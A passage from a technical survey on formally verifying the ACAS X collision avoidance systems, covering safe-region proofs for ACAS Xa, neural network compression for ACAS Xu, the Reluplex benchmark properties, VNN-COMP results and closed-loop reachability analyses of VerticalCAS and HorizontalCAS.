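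$$p \rightarrow [\alpha]\, q,$$

which means that if condition $p$ holds at the start, condition $q$ holds after every possible run of $\alpha$. Here $p$ includes the requirement that the intruder starts in the safe region, and $q$ is the absence of an NMAC.

The researchers prove that no NMAC can occur by showing that an intruder inside the safe region stays there during each repetition, and that no position in the region is an NMAC. The theorem provers KeYmaera and KeYmaera X, which check mathematical proofs about hybrid systems, verified the argument.

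The proof is easier when the region is defined by a condition that must hold at every time $t$. But a computer cannot check infinitely many values of $t$ for each of billions of states. The researchers therefore worked out the region's boundary by hand as a set of inequalities without $t$, and proved that the two definitions are equivalent.

They also proved that it is enough to analyze two-dimensional, head-on encounters. For example, if the straight paths would pass 300 feet apart horizontally, the three-dimensional encounter is equivalent to a head-on one with the 500-foot limit reduced to $\sqrt{500^2 - 300^2} = 400$ feet.

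### Comparing the safe regions with the table

The researchers then compared the regions with run 13 of ACAS Xa, a version still under development. Its grid has 648,591,384,375 points. At each point, a program looked up the table's advice and tested whether the intruder was in the safe region for that advice. If the advice failed the test and another advisory would have passed, the point counted as a counterexample.

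"Clear of conflict" needs a different test because it gives the pilot no instruction. It passes if ACAS X can still issue a safe advisory after the pilot accelerates up or down for another second.

In the 2015 comparison, with a three-second delay, 2.3% of the points, or about 15 billion, were counterexamples. At the other 97.7%, either the table's advice passed or no advisory did, so that figure is not the share proved safe. For the same delay and acceleration, the 2016 article reports 15 billion counterexamples and another 11.6 billion points where no advisory passed. It also states that this test covered only the roughly 196 billion points at which the previous output was "clear of conflict". Of those points, about 8% were counterexamples, about 6% had no advisory that passed, and the table's advice was provably safe at the remaining 86%.

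The developers objected that the test was too strict. It requires each advisory to be safe even if the system never changes it. But ACAS X often begins with a mild instruction, or none, and strengthens it only if the danger grows. When the team tested counterexamples in the full system, later advisories resolved many but not all of them.

Jeannin and colleagues therefore introduced a weaker requirement. An advisory is "safeable" if it is already safe or if a later advisory can still make it safe. To test this, the program finds the lowest and highest paths the ownship could follow until the pilot responds to a second advisory. A first advisory to climb passes if the strongest climb would be safe from the end of the lowest path, or if the strongest descent would be safe from the end of the highest.

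The researchers ran this test on the whole grid with 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration, which took about eight days on 480 processor cores. The number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, or 0.005% to 0.14% of all points.

A point counts as a counterexample only if a better advisory is available, so the count can fall because fewer points have one. If pilots barely accelerate before responding, lengthening the first delay from zero to five seconds reduces the counterexamples from 266 million to 32 million, but it also raises the number of points where no advisory passes from 11.0 billion to 11.6 billion.

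None of these tests covers the states between grid points, where ACAS X interpolates. Suppose that at one grid point the costs are 0 for climbing, 10 for descending and 4 for levelling off, and that at the next they are 10, 0 and 4. Halfway between them, the costs are 5, 5 and 4, so the system advises levelling off, although this is not the best action at either point. The comparison also leaves out the online costs, such as those that account for the ground and for coordination with other aircraft.

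### What a counterexample can mean

Some counterexamples are defects. In one, the intruder is 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet above, and the aircraft are closing at 180 feet per second. The ownship is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and the intruder is descending at the same rate. If both continue, they cross in altitude well before they meet horizontally, and the ownship passes about 1,000 feet above the intruder.

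The table's advisory, however, is "do not climb". A pilot who follows it gains another 155 feet while levelling off. In the 22 seconds before the aircraft meet, the intruder descends to 89 feet above the ownship's starting altitude, so the two pass only about 66 feet apart. Jeannin and colleagues report that the main cause was a poor estimate of the time left before the aircraft met, and that the developers were improving this estimate. The team had already found a similar case in simulation.

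In another case, no later advisory can correct the first. The ownship is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, 300 feet below an intruder descending at 3,000. The table gives the advisory "maintain descent". The strongest descent ACAS X can order is 2,500 feet per minute, so the intruder continues to gain on the ownship. Ordering a climb instead would have avoided the NMAC.

Other counterexamples result from designing the system to alert less often. A system that treated every state outside the safe regions as an emergency would interrupt pilots in many encounters that end harmlessly. The developers accept a mild first advisory, or none, when there is time to act later and the intruder will probably level off or move away. The proof does not include these probabilities, so it cannot establish whether the tradeoff is worthwhile.

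Worst-case assumptions also produce failures that matter little in practice. In one published case, the pilot is told not to climb but accelerates upward for three seconds before complying. In another, the aircraft come within 484 feet horizontally and 99.84 feet vertically. Two more inches of vertical separation would have prevented the NMAC, but in the test it counts the same as a direct hit.

Some states have no safe advisory. If two aircraft are at the same altitude and a few seconds apart, nothing the pilot can do will prevent an NMAC. These states don't count as counterexamples, since no alternative advisory passes either. But an NMAC may still be avoidable in a state where every advisory fails the test. The safeable test, for instance, requires one follow-up advisory that works for every path the pilot might take, whereas ACAS X chooses the follow-up after seeing which path the pilot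 took. To reduce the number of states where an NMAC is unavoidable, designers have to examine the advisories given earlier in the encounter.

The researchers discussed with the developers how to build the safe regions into ACAS X. The optimisation could heavily penalise any advisory outside its safe region, the system could apply a similar penalty online during flight, or a separate check could replace unsafe advisories just before the pilot receives them. The check has the strongest theoretical guarantee but needs an extra component. Any of these changes could bring back some of the alerts that the designers had worked to remove.

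Kouskoulas, who worked on these proofs, belonged to the group appointed in 2013 to verify ACAS X independently. In *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics* (2017), Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues write that the analysis of early versions found hundreds of millions of unsafe states that standard simulation and testing had missed. They also point out that ACAS X has no precise list of requirements. Its informal goal is to be safer than TCAS and to alert better, which a theorem prover cannot check.

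### When the intruder can manoeuvre

The straight-line assumption excludes many of the encounters that worried the designers most, such as an intruder that levels off or turns. For the final version of ACAS Xa, run 15, Kouskoulas and colleagues developed a method that lets both aircraft turn and accelerate. It first calculates the periods when the aircraft could be within 500 feet horizontally. In one example with two turning aircraft, these periods are from 11.2 to 20.7 seconds and from 43.5 to 53.0 seconds. It then calculates the highest and lowest altitude each aircraft could reach at every moment. If the two altitude ranges stay more than 100 feet apart throughout these periods, no NMAC can occur.

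*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) treats the encounter as a game between two pilots. The intruder's pilot need not be hostile, but might interfere by mistake. The ownship wins if it avoids an NMAC no matter what the intruder does within set limits.

In the vertical game, the intruder can accelerate up or down by at most $c$ and can change its acceleration at any time. The ownship does not know the intruder's acceleration. Its winning strategy for a climb is to accelerate upward at $a + c$ until it reaches the required climb rate relative to the intruder. The relative acceleration is then at least $a$, even if the intruder accelerates upward at $c$. The ownship therefore does at least as well relative to the intruder as it would against one that flies straight, so the same safe region applies.

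The proof assumes that the ownship can accelerate at $a + c$, because no strategy can guarantee safety against every manoeuvre of a more agile intruder. If $c$ is a quarter of g, the pilot has to accelerate at half of g, twice the acceleration ACAS X assumes after a first advisory.

After reaching the required relative rate, the ownship keeps accelerating at $c$ in case the intruder does the same. If $c$ is one eighth of g and the intruder flies straight, the ownship's climb rate rises by 2,400 feet per minute every ten seconds. This strategy is valid in the mathematical model, but no airliner could follow it for long. A second version of the game limits the relative climb rate and lets the pilot respond whenever that rate is about to leave the permitted range.

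In the horizontal game, the intruder can vary the closing speed between zero and a fixed maximum but cannot turn back, so the ownship must be clear of the intruder's altitude from the earliest moment the aircraft could meet. In the numerical case above, with no pilot delay, the system would have to issue the climb advisory at least 4,900 feet away if the closing speed stayed at 800 feet per second. If the intruder could raise the closing speed to 1,000 feet per second, the distance would be about 6,100 feet.

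The earlier proofs showed that a pilot would avoid an NMAC by obeying a safe advisory in any way, whereas Cleaveland and colleagues use games to prove that at least one way of flying avoids it. A pilot who accelerates at the quarter of g that ACAS X assumes might still collide with a manoeuvring intruder, even though a winning strategy exists.

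## ACAS Xu neural networks and the ten properties used to test verifiers

ACAS Xu, the version for large drones, has a table for turns that is too large for the computers on most aircraft. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, replaced it with neural networks that take up about a thousandth of the memory. A program can check a table entry by entry, as Jeannin and colleagues did for ACAS Xa, but a network is harder to check. It accepts any combination of real numbers, so nobody can list all its outputs.

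### A table too large for the aircraft

The table for turns has seven state variables: the distance $\rho$ to the intruder, the angle $\theta$ to the intruder relative to the ownship's heading, the intruder's heading $\psi$ relative to the ownship's, the two speeds, the time $\tau$ until vertical separation is lost, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are COC, weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second.

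Dynamic programming produces a table of hundreds of gigabytes. Dropping grid points where the scores change smoothly makes it 180 times smaller, but the remaining 120 million points, with five scores each, still take more than 2 gigabytes. A modern computer could easily hold this, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted the system to run on existing avionics, for which 120 megabytes would be small enough.

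A decision tree of up to 100 megabytes gave different advice from the table at more than 6% of the grid points. A neural network with about 600,000 parameters differed at only 2% and took up 2.4 megabytes. But evaluating the network took 50 times as long as a table lookup, and the system may need hundreds of evaluations every second, because there can be up to 30 intruders, each with several possible states to evaluate.

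Julian and colleagues therefore divided the work among 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine values of $\tau$ and five previous advisories. The system runs only one network for each state, which made the networks slightly faster than the table without using more memory.

Each network takes the other five variables as inputs, passes them through six layers of units, and outputs five scores. The networks that verification researchers use have 50 units per layer, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Those in the 2018 paper have 45 units per layer, and the system selects the advisory with the highest score. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs using learned weights, adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit function, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$.

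### Training the networks to keep the table's choices

The usual way to fit a network to a table is to minimise the squared error of its scores, but even small errors can change the advice. Suppose higher scores are better, and the table gives the best advisory a score of 10 and the next best 9. A network that outputs 9.4 and 9.6 picks the wrong advisory, while one that outputs 10.6 and 8.4 picks the right one, even though its errors are the same size.

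Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss, which increases the penalty when the network scores the best advisory too low or any other advisory too high. The increase is four times as large for the best advisory, because every state has one best advisory and four others. With this loss, the network reproduced each kind of turn advisory in 90–94% of the states where the table gives it, compared with 72–74% with ordinary squared error. The system averages the scores over the possible states, so training the network only to predict the best advisory would not have been enough.

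The researchers then compared the table with three successive versions of the 45 networks in 10 million simulated encounters:

| Version | NMACs per million | Encounters with an alert | With a reversal | With a split advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 147 | 67.1% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| First networks | 185 | 56.7% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| COC penalty removed from training | 156 | 61.0% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
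| Online costs included in training | 145 | 65.1% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

The first networks had 25% more NMACs than the table. One cause was a penalty that discourages the system from ending an advisory while the aircraft are still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. The penalty starts abruptly at the edge of a band of states. Because a network's output is continuous, the networks fitted this edge badly and lost accuracy elsewhere too. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and had the system add it back with a formula.

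The other cause was the asymmetric loss itself, which widens the gap between the best advisory and the rest. As a result, the online costs that the system adds in flight often failed to change the chosen advisory when they should have. The final networks were trained on the advisories that the table gives after these costs are added.

The final networks had 1.4% fewer NMACs than the table, a difference within sampling error, and 16% more encounters with a reversal. Julian and colleagues argue that a smooth function can improve on the table, which treats each state as the nearest grid point, and they show two encounters in which only the networks avoid an NMAC. The simulations suggest that the networks are about as safe as the table on average.

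### The ten properties

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out to prove statements about whole regions of inputs. (Guy Katz led this work. Sydney Katz is the first author of the 2025 survey cited in earlier sections.) Reluplex is the name of their verifier, and they tested it on ten properties of the 45 networks. Each is an input-output property, which specifies a region of inputs and what the network must output there. Property 3, for example, is

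$$\left.\begin{aligned} 1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad |\theta| \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10 \\ v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960 \end{aligned}\right\} \;\Rightarrow\; y_{\text{COC}} > \min_{a \ne \text{COC}} y_a.$$

Distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians, and $y_a$ is the score of advisory $a$. In this region, the intruder is close ahead and flying towards the ownship. COC must not have the lowest score, so the network has to advise a turn.

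Property 8 applies only to the network for a previous advisory of "weak left" and a $\tau$ of 100 seconds:

$$\left.\begin{aligned} 0 \le \rho \le 60760,\quad -\pi \le \theta \le -0.75\pi,\quad |\psi| \le 0.1 \\ 600 \le v_{\text{own}} \le 1200,\quad 600 \le v_{\text{int}} \le 1200 \end{aligned}\right\} \;\Rightarrow\; \min(y_{\text{WL}}, y_{\text{COC}}) \le \min(y_{\text{WR}}, y_{\text{SL}}, y_{\text{SR}}).$$

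Here the intruder is behind the ownship, to the right, and flying in nearly the same direction. The network must either continue the weak left turn (WL) or give no advisory. The other subscripts stand for weak right, strong left and strong right.

The table lists all ten properties with the original results.

| Property | Situation | Required output | Networks: holds / violated / timed out | Total time (hours) |
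|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | COC score of at most 1,500 | 41 / 0 / 4 | 110 |
| 2 | Intruder distant and much slower | COC does not have the worst score | 1 / 35 / 0 | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead, flying towards the ownship | Not COC | 42 / 0 / 0 | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder close ahead, flying away but slower | Not COC | 42 / 0 / 0 | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder very near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 / 0 / 0 | 5.4 |
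| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | COC | 1 / 0 / 0 | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 0 / 0 / 1 | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | COC or weak left | 0 / 1 / 0 | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder near, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | 1 / 0 / 0 | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away | COC | 1 / 0 / 0 | 5.5 |

### How a verifier splits on ReLU units

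A verifier proves a property by searching for an input that violates it and showing that none exists. The ReLU units make this difficult. Each is either active, passing its value on unchanged, or inactive, outputting zero. If the state of every unit were known, the network would be a linear function, and linear programming could settle the question quickly. But 300 units have $2^{300}$ combinations of states. Katz, Barrett and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, and therefore hard in general.

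A network with one input and two units shows how the search works. Let

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x-1),$$

and suppose we want to prove that $y$ stays below 1.2 whenever $x$ is between −1 and 2. Looking at each unit separately, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ is at most 2 and $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ is at least 0. This shows only that $y \le 2$, so the verifier splits on $\text{ReLU}(x)$:

- **Inactive** ($x \le 0$). Then $x - 1$ is negative, so the other unit is inactive too, and $y = 0$.
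- **Active** ($x \ge 0$). Now $y = x - \text{ReLU}(x-1)$, and the other unit could still be in either state, so the verifier splits again. If that unit is inactive, then $x \le 1$ and $y = x \le 1$. If it is active, then $y = x - (x-1) = 1$.

No case reaches 1.2, so the property holds. The verifier needed three cases instead of four because making one unit inactive also fixed the state of the other. Verifying larger networks depends on skipping cases in this way. After Reluplex had split on about 10% of the units, the resulting bounds often determined the states of all the others.

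Reluplex also delays splitting. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It starts with trial values that may violate some of the ReLU equations, then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits on a unit only after repairing its equation five times.

Newer verifiers often place straight lines above and below each unit's output. In the example, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ is never above the line $\tfrac23(x+1)$, and $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ is never below $\alpha(x-1)$ for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Therefore

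$$y \le \tfrac23(x+1) - \alpha(x-1).$$

With $\alpha = \tfrac23$, the terms in $x$ cancel and the bound is $\tfrac43$. This is lower than 2 but still above 1.2, so the verifier has to split on $\text{ReLU}(x)$. In the active case, $y \le x - \alpha(x-1)$, which equals 1 when $\alpha = 1$. This bound is below 1.2, so the second split is unnecessary. The verifier α,β-CROWN chooses such slopes automatically, includes the splits in its bounds, and runs these calculations on a graphics processor.

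### From hours to seconds

In 2017, Reluplex solved 166 of the 171 combinations of property and network in about ten days of computing. It was also compared with general-purpose solvers on eight simpler problems involving two of the networks. Gurobi, the best of those solvers, solved three within four hours. Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less.

Reluplex found that 35 networks violated property 2. Katz, Barrett and colleagues later judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The violation of property 8 was a real disagreement between the network and the table. The same disagreement had appeared in simulations, and the team planned to retrain that network.

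Since 2020, an annual competition called VNN-COMP has compared verifiers on shared benchmarks. Its ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 instances, which cover properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. A verifier has 116 seconds for each instance. It gets 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one.

α,β-CROWN won the 2025 competition overall, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026, three verifiers solved every ACAS Xu instance, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The table shows some of the 13 entrants.

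| Verifier | Reported as holding | Violations found | Penalised answers | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck (each) | 139 | 47 | 0 | 100% |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 0 | 98.9% |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 0 | 98.4% |
| nnenum | 139 | 44 | 1 | 98.4% |
| SobolBox | 115 | 42 | 0 | 84.4% |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 0 | 49.5% |
| Agate | 85 | 0 | 46 | 45.7% |

Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, solved half the benchmark. It searches for counterexamples, then tries to prove the property using linear bounds without splitting.

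The first 45 instances in the competition's list of run times, presumably property 1 on each of the 45 networks, all hold. PyRAT proved each in less than three seconds, while Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours on 41 networks and timed out on the other four. Some of the improvement comes from hardware, since PyRAT ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors and a graphics card.

A claimed violation is easy to check because the verifier must supply an input that breaks the property, and the organisers run the network on it. There is no similar check when a verifier reports that a property holds. SobolBox, for instance, only samples and optimises, and its developer says that its positive answers are not proofs. It still received full credit for 115 of them because nobody found a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

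### Measuring how often a property fails

A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish a network that violates a property at a single point from one that violates it almost everywhere. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that the property holds when the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. ACAS Xu is one of its benchmarks.

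The method divides the input space into boxes and uses linear bounds to classify each as safe (the property holds everywhere in the box), unsafe (it fails everywhere in the box) or unknown. The probability that the property holds is at least the total probability of the safe boxes and at most 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes. The method then divides the most probable unknown box and repeats until the total probability of the unknown boxes is below a chosen limit.

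In the two-unit example, suppose $x$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and the property is $y \le 0.5$. The property holds for every $x$ below 0, which has probability 0.5, and fails for every $x$ above 1, which has probability 0.023, so the probability that it holds is between 0.5 and 0.977. If the program divides the middle box at 0.4 and 0.6, the bounds tighten to 0.788 and 0.885. The exact probability is 0.841.

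Deciding where to divide the input space is difficult, because equal divisions waste effort on regions that are entirely safe or unsafe. Li and colleagues sample points, keep mostly those whose outputs are close to breaking the property, and fit a regression tree to them, so that the new boxes follow the boundary between safe and unsafe regions. They report a speedup of up to ten times over basic branch-and-bound methods.

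These bounds are useful for deciding which violations deserve attention, but they depend on the input distribution. A Gaussian distribution around one state is a reasonable model of sensor noise, though it doesn't describe how often drones meet in that state. Estimating that frequency would require an encounter model like those used to test ACAS Xa.

### The properties as safety requirements

Katz, Barrett and colleagues wrote the ten properties themselves rather than taking them from a regulator or a safety analysis. They started with a plot of the advice for a head-on encounter, which showed large regions with the same advisory. The plot came from a finite set of samples, so the networks could have given wrong advice between the sampled points. The properties check that the networks do not advise unnecessary turns, that the alerting regions are consistent, and that strong turns do not appear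 when vertical separation will last a long time. These are sensible expectations of a network meant to imitate the table, but none of them guarantees that the aircraft will avoid an NMAC.

The properties also cover very little of the input space. The networks accept distances up to 60,760 feet, any angles, and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. If all input combinations count equally, property 3 covers about one part in 40 million. Properties 1 to 4 are the only ones that apply to 40 of the 45 networks, and together they cover about 0.02% of each network's inputs. Nearly all of that is the region for properties 1 and 2, where the intruder is more than nine nautical miles away. Property 7 is the exception, since it covers every input of one network.

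Some of the regions also cover encounters in which an advisory would come too late to help. In property 3, the intruder is at most 1,800 feet away and the aircraft are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, even a strong turn started immediately would move the ownship only about 22 feet sideways. In property 5, the intruder is between 250 and 400 feet away, already within the horizontal limit of an NMAC.

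For other networks, property 3 may require an unnecessary alert. It also applies when $\tau$ is 40 seconds, in which case two aircraft that keep flying straight will pass each other about 39 seconds before they lose vertical separation.

A network could therefore satisfy all ten properties and still be useless. It could output COC everywhere except in the small regions where properties 3, 4, 5 and 9 require a turn. In a fast head-on encounter, it would then give no alert until the intruder was 1,800 feet away. Properties 3 and 4 also don't specify the direction of the turn, so the network could turn the ownship towards the intruder or alternate between left and right every second. Each property concerns the output at one instant, so ruling out such behaviour requires checking the whole encounter.

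The evidence that the real networks are much better than this comes from the simulations, not from the ten proofs. The proofs also apply only to the scores of a single network with exact inputs, before the averaging and online costs that can change the final advice. Katz, Barrett and colleagues suggested combining their method with the safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues to check that following a network's advice avoids collisions.

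### Reasons to keep the benchmark

Three verifiers solve every instance, so the benchmark can no longer rank the best ones. Methods that divide the input space also have an advantage, because they work well with five inputs but poorly with the thousands of inputs in an image. Developers have had years to tune their programs to these instances. Many of the violations are not faults, since at least 35 of the 47 are the violations of property 2 that Katz, Barrett and colleagues had judged acceptable.

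A largely solved benchmark still helps catch mistakes because its answers are well established. In 2026, Agate lost points on 46 of the 47 violated instances, which its developer attributes to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. A developer can find such a bug in minutes on ACAS Xu networks. On a harder benchmark, where nobody knows the right answers, a verifier's false report that a property holds may go unnoticed.

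Keeping the instances the same also lets researchers measure progress over nearly a decade. Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions include benchmarks for comparing results from year to year, and the ACAS Xu instances already allow this to some extent. They remain a fair test for a new verifier because about half of them still require more than a basic method, as SuperSimple's score of 49.5% shows.

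Researchers can also make existing problems harder with Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more units whose state is uncertain. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances in a set that included rewritten ACAS Xu networks, while PyRAT solved 78%. The 2026 competition also introduced two new ACAS Xu benchmarks in a format that can express properties of several networks at once. On the "isomorphic" benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances, PyRAT 40 and Vibecheck 38.

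## Verifying a neural network over a whole encounter

A series of correct single outputs can still bring two aircraft together. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) found such an encounter for the 45 ACAS Xu networks. The ownship is a drone flying at 114 feet per second, or 68 knots. An intruder at the same altitude approaches from behind and to the left at 1,100 feet per second. If both flew straight, they would pass about 4,260 feet apart.

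| Time (s) | Distance (ft) | Where the intruder is | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61,462 | Behind, to the left | COC |
| 7 | 54,540 | Behind, to the left | Weak right |
| 17 | 44,683 | Directly behind | Weak right |
| 54 | 7,604 | Behind, to the right | Strong right |
| 58 | 3,418 | To the right | Weak right |
| 61 | 254 | To the right | NMAC |

Without the advice, there would have been no NMAC, although each piece of it looks reasonable. The intruder is ten times as fast and approaches from the left, so the system turns the drone right. It then keeps to that decision and strengthens the turn when the intruder is close. In 54 seconds, the turn takes the drone about 3,700 feet to the right of its original path and leaves it 1,900 feet behind where it would have been. That puts it almost exactly where the intruder is passing.

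Closed-loop verification checks the network together with the motion of the aircraft, because each advisory changes the state the network receives a second later.

### VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS

Some ACAS X systems were still unavailable to the public in 2019, so *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) introduced two simplified systems whose code is all public. VerticalCAS loosely imitates an early prototype of ACAS Xa, and HorizontalCAS an early prototype of ACAS Xu.

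| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories | COC and 8 for climbing or descending | COC and 4 turns |
| States in the table | 36.4 million | 21.8 million |
| Networks | 9 | 40 |
| Memory for the table | 1.22 GB | 40.6 MB |
| Memory for the networks | 103 KB | 442 KB |
| Network agrees with table | 94.9% | 97.9% |
| Main simplification in the networks | Intruder flies level | Speeds fixed at 200 and 185 ft/s |

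Neither is a certified system. ACAS Xa chooses its advice from a table and contains no neural network, so a fault in a VerticalCAS network is not a fault in ACAS Xa. Several sets of networks share the name VerticalCAS. Researchers trained them for different papers, with 100 to 270 hidden units per network, so a proof about one set does not apply to another.

### Checking each advisory against a safe region

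One way to verify a network over a whole encounter is to prove that each output meets a condition strong enough to keep the whole encounter safe. The proofs about ACAS Xa use such a condition, which requires each advisory to be "safeable", meaning that it is already safe or can be corrected later. If a network always gives a safeable advisory when one exists, an encounter that starts in a safeable state never leads to an NMAC.

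*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* describes how to check this condition for VerticalCAS with the verifier Reluplex. Reluplex accepts only linear conditions, but an aircraft that accelerates steadily follows a parabola, so the safeable regions have curved edges. The researchers adapted them in four steps:

1. The network receives the time $\tau$ but not the closing speed, so nobody can tell from its inputs how long the aircraft will stay within 500 feet horizontally. The researchers assumed the worst case, in which the aircraft never separate horizontally again.
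2. They divided the ownship's vertical rate into 100 ranges of 2 feet per second and used the worst rate in each.
3. They replaced the curved edges with straight lines, placed so that the unsafe region could only grow.
4. They cut the result into thin slices of time. For each slice, they asked Reluplex whether the network could give an unsafeable advisory where a safeable one existed.

Reluplex solved 42,032 such queries in 11 hours and found a counterexample for 3,957 of them, or 9.4%. In about two thirds of these, the faulty output was COC. The counterexamples were most common about seven seconds before the loss of horizontal separation, when little time remains to correct a mistake.

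Approximating the curve with straight line segments did not cause the counterexamples. In a separate test, the researchers varied the length of the segments from 0.125 to 2 seconds and also placed them on the other side of the curve. They found 1,476 counterexamples every time.

Some counterexamples do arise because the condition is strict. At certain points, the region where climbing is unsafe touches the region where descending is unsafe. To pass the test, the network would have to switch from one advisory to the other at exactly those points, which no approximation of a table will do. The paper suggests checking only states where at least two advisories are safeable, which would leave the network some room to switch. The test also includes states that an encounter might never reach if the network's earlier advice were good.

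In this test, the pilot obeys at once, the measurements are exact and the intruder flies straight. The researchers left pilot delay to later work. A delay could raise or lower the number of counterexamples, as in the comparison for ACAS Xa.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) removes the error caused by approximating curves with straight lines. Its program first uses a linear verifier to find regions that might contain counterexamples. Within each region, each ReLU unit is either always active or always inactive, so the network is a linear function. A second solver can then test that function against the original curved condition.

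They applied the program to VerticalCAS networks with 270 hidden units, assuming a level intruder and ignoring COC outputs. Of the eight networks they tested, the two that run after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe for encounters of any length. The other six had between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions each. In one example, the network changes an order to climb at 1,500 feet per minute to an order to descend at that rate, and an NMAC follows six seconds later.

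Even the two safe networks had counterexamples once the intruder could climb or descend. They also cannot make the whole system safe, because each advisory determines which network runs next, and an encounter can pass from a safe network to an unsafe one within a second.

### Following every encounter forwards

Julian and Kochenderfer used a method that needs no safe regions. They divide the state space into small cells and use a verifier to find every advisory the network could give in each cell. If a cell allows two advisories, they assume that either is possible anywhere in it. Starting from all the cells where an encounter can begin, they compute which cells the aircraft could occupy one second later, and repeat this until the aircraft could reach an NMAC or the set of cells stops changing.

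If no reachable cell contains an NMAC, the network is safe under the stated assumptions. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because each step rounds the possible positions up to whole cells and may therefore count an NMAC as reachable when no real encounter leads there.

For VerticalCAS, the researchers used 653,600 cells and assumed a level intruder and exact measurements. They first had the pilot respond immediately with an acceleration of 12.2 feet per second squared to an ordinary climb or descent order, and 13.4 to a strengthened one. They then let the acceleration vary by increasing amounts:

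| Allowed variation (ft/s²) | Smallest vertical separation at $\tau = 0$ (ft) | Safety proved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | Yes |
| 2 | 215 | Yes |
| 4 | 113 | Yes |
| 5 | 101 | Yes |
| 6 | 12 | No |

A variation of 5 covers the quarter-g acceleration that ACAS X assumes for a first advisory. The guarantee also holds after $\tau = 0$, because the set of reachable cells stopped changing 29 seconds later and never included a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

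The assumption that the pilot responds immediately matters much more. If the pilot may still be following any advisory from the last three seconds, an NMAC becomes reachable even with no variation in acceleration. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) explains how this happens in an earlier set of networks. The ownship is slightly below the intruder, so the system orders a descent. The pilot is still climbing and passes through the intruder's altitude. The ownship is now above, so the system orders a climb, but the pilot has just begun to descend. This can repeat until the aircraft meet.

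Each of these orders is right for the ownship's position at that moment. When the researchers allowed only one reversal per encounter, they could again prove safety with the three-second delay. The designers of ACAS Xa had added the same rule after seeing repeated reversals in simulation.

HorizontalCAS was harder to verify. It needed 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time to find the possible advisories. With an intruder that flies straight and an ownship that turns at exactly the advised rate, the aircraft always stay at least 1,046 feet apart. Julian and Kochenderfer then relaxed the assumptions one at a time:

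- **Turn rates.** If both aircraft may deviate even slightly from the expected turn rates, the proof fails. The researchers retrained the networks from a table with a lower alert cost and could then allow deviations of 0.2 degrees per second, but the new networks alert more often.
- **Sensor error.** With position errors of up to 5% of the distance, the proof fails because many cells allow both a strong left turn and a strong right turn. The network might therefore keep reversing its advice until the aircraft meet.
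- **Intruder speed.** If the intruder is as fast as the ownship, the proof fails because the rounding lets the intruder come closer than it really could.

If an intruder can manoeuvre at least as well as the ownship, it can chase the ownship into an NMAC, so this method cannot guarantee safety.

### Bounding the probability of an NMAC

A yes-or-no verdict does not distinguish a nearly impossible sequence of bad manoeuvres from a common one. If a pilot accelerates in the wrong direction with probability 0.2 each second, the probability of doing so for ten seconds in a row is about one in ten million, but a forward search would still count every NMAC that results.

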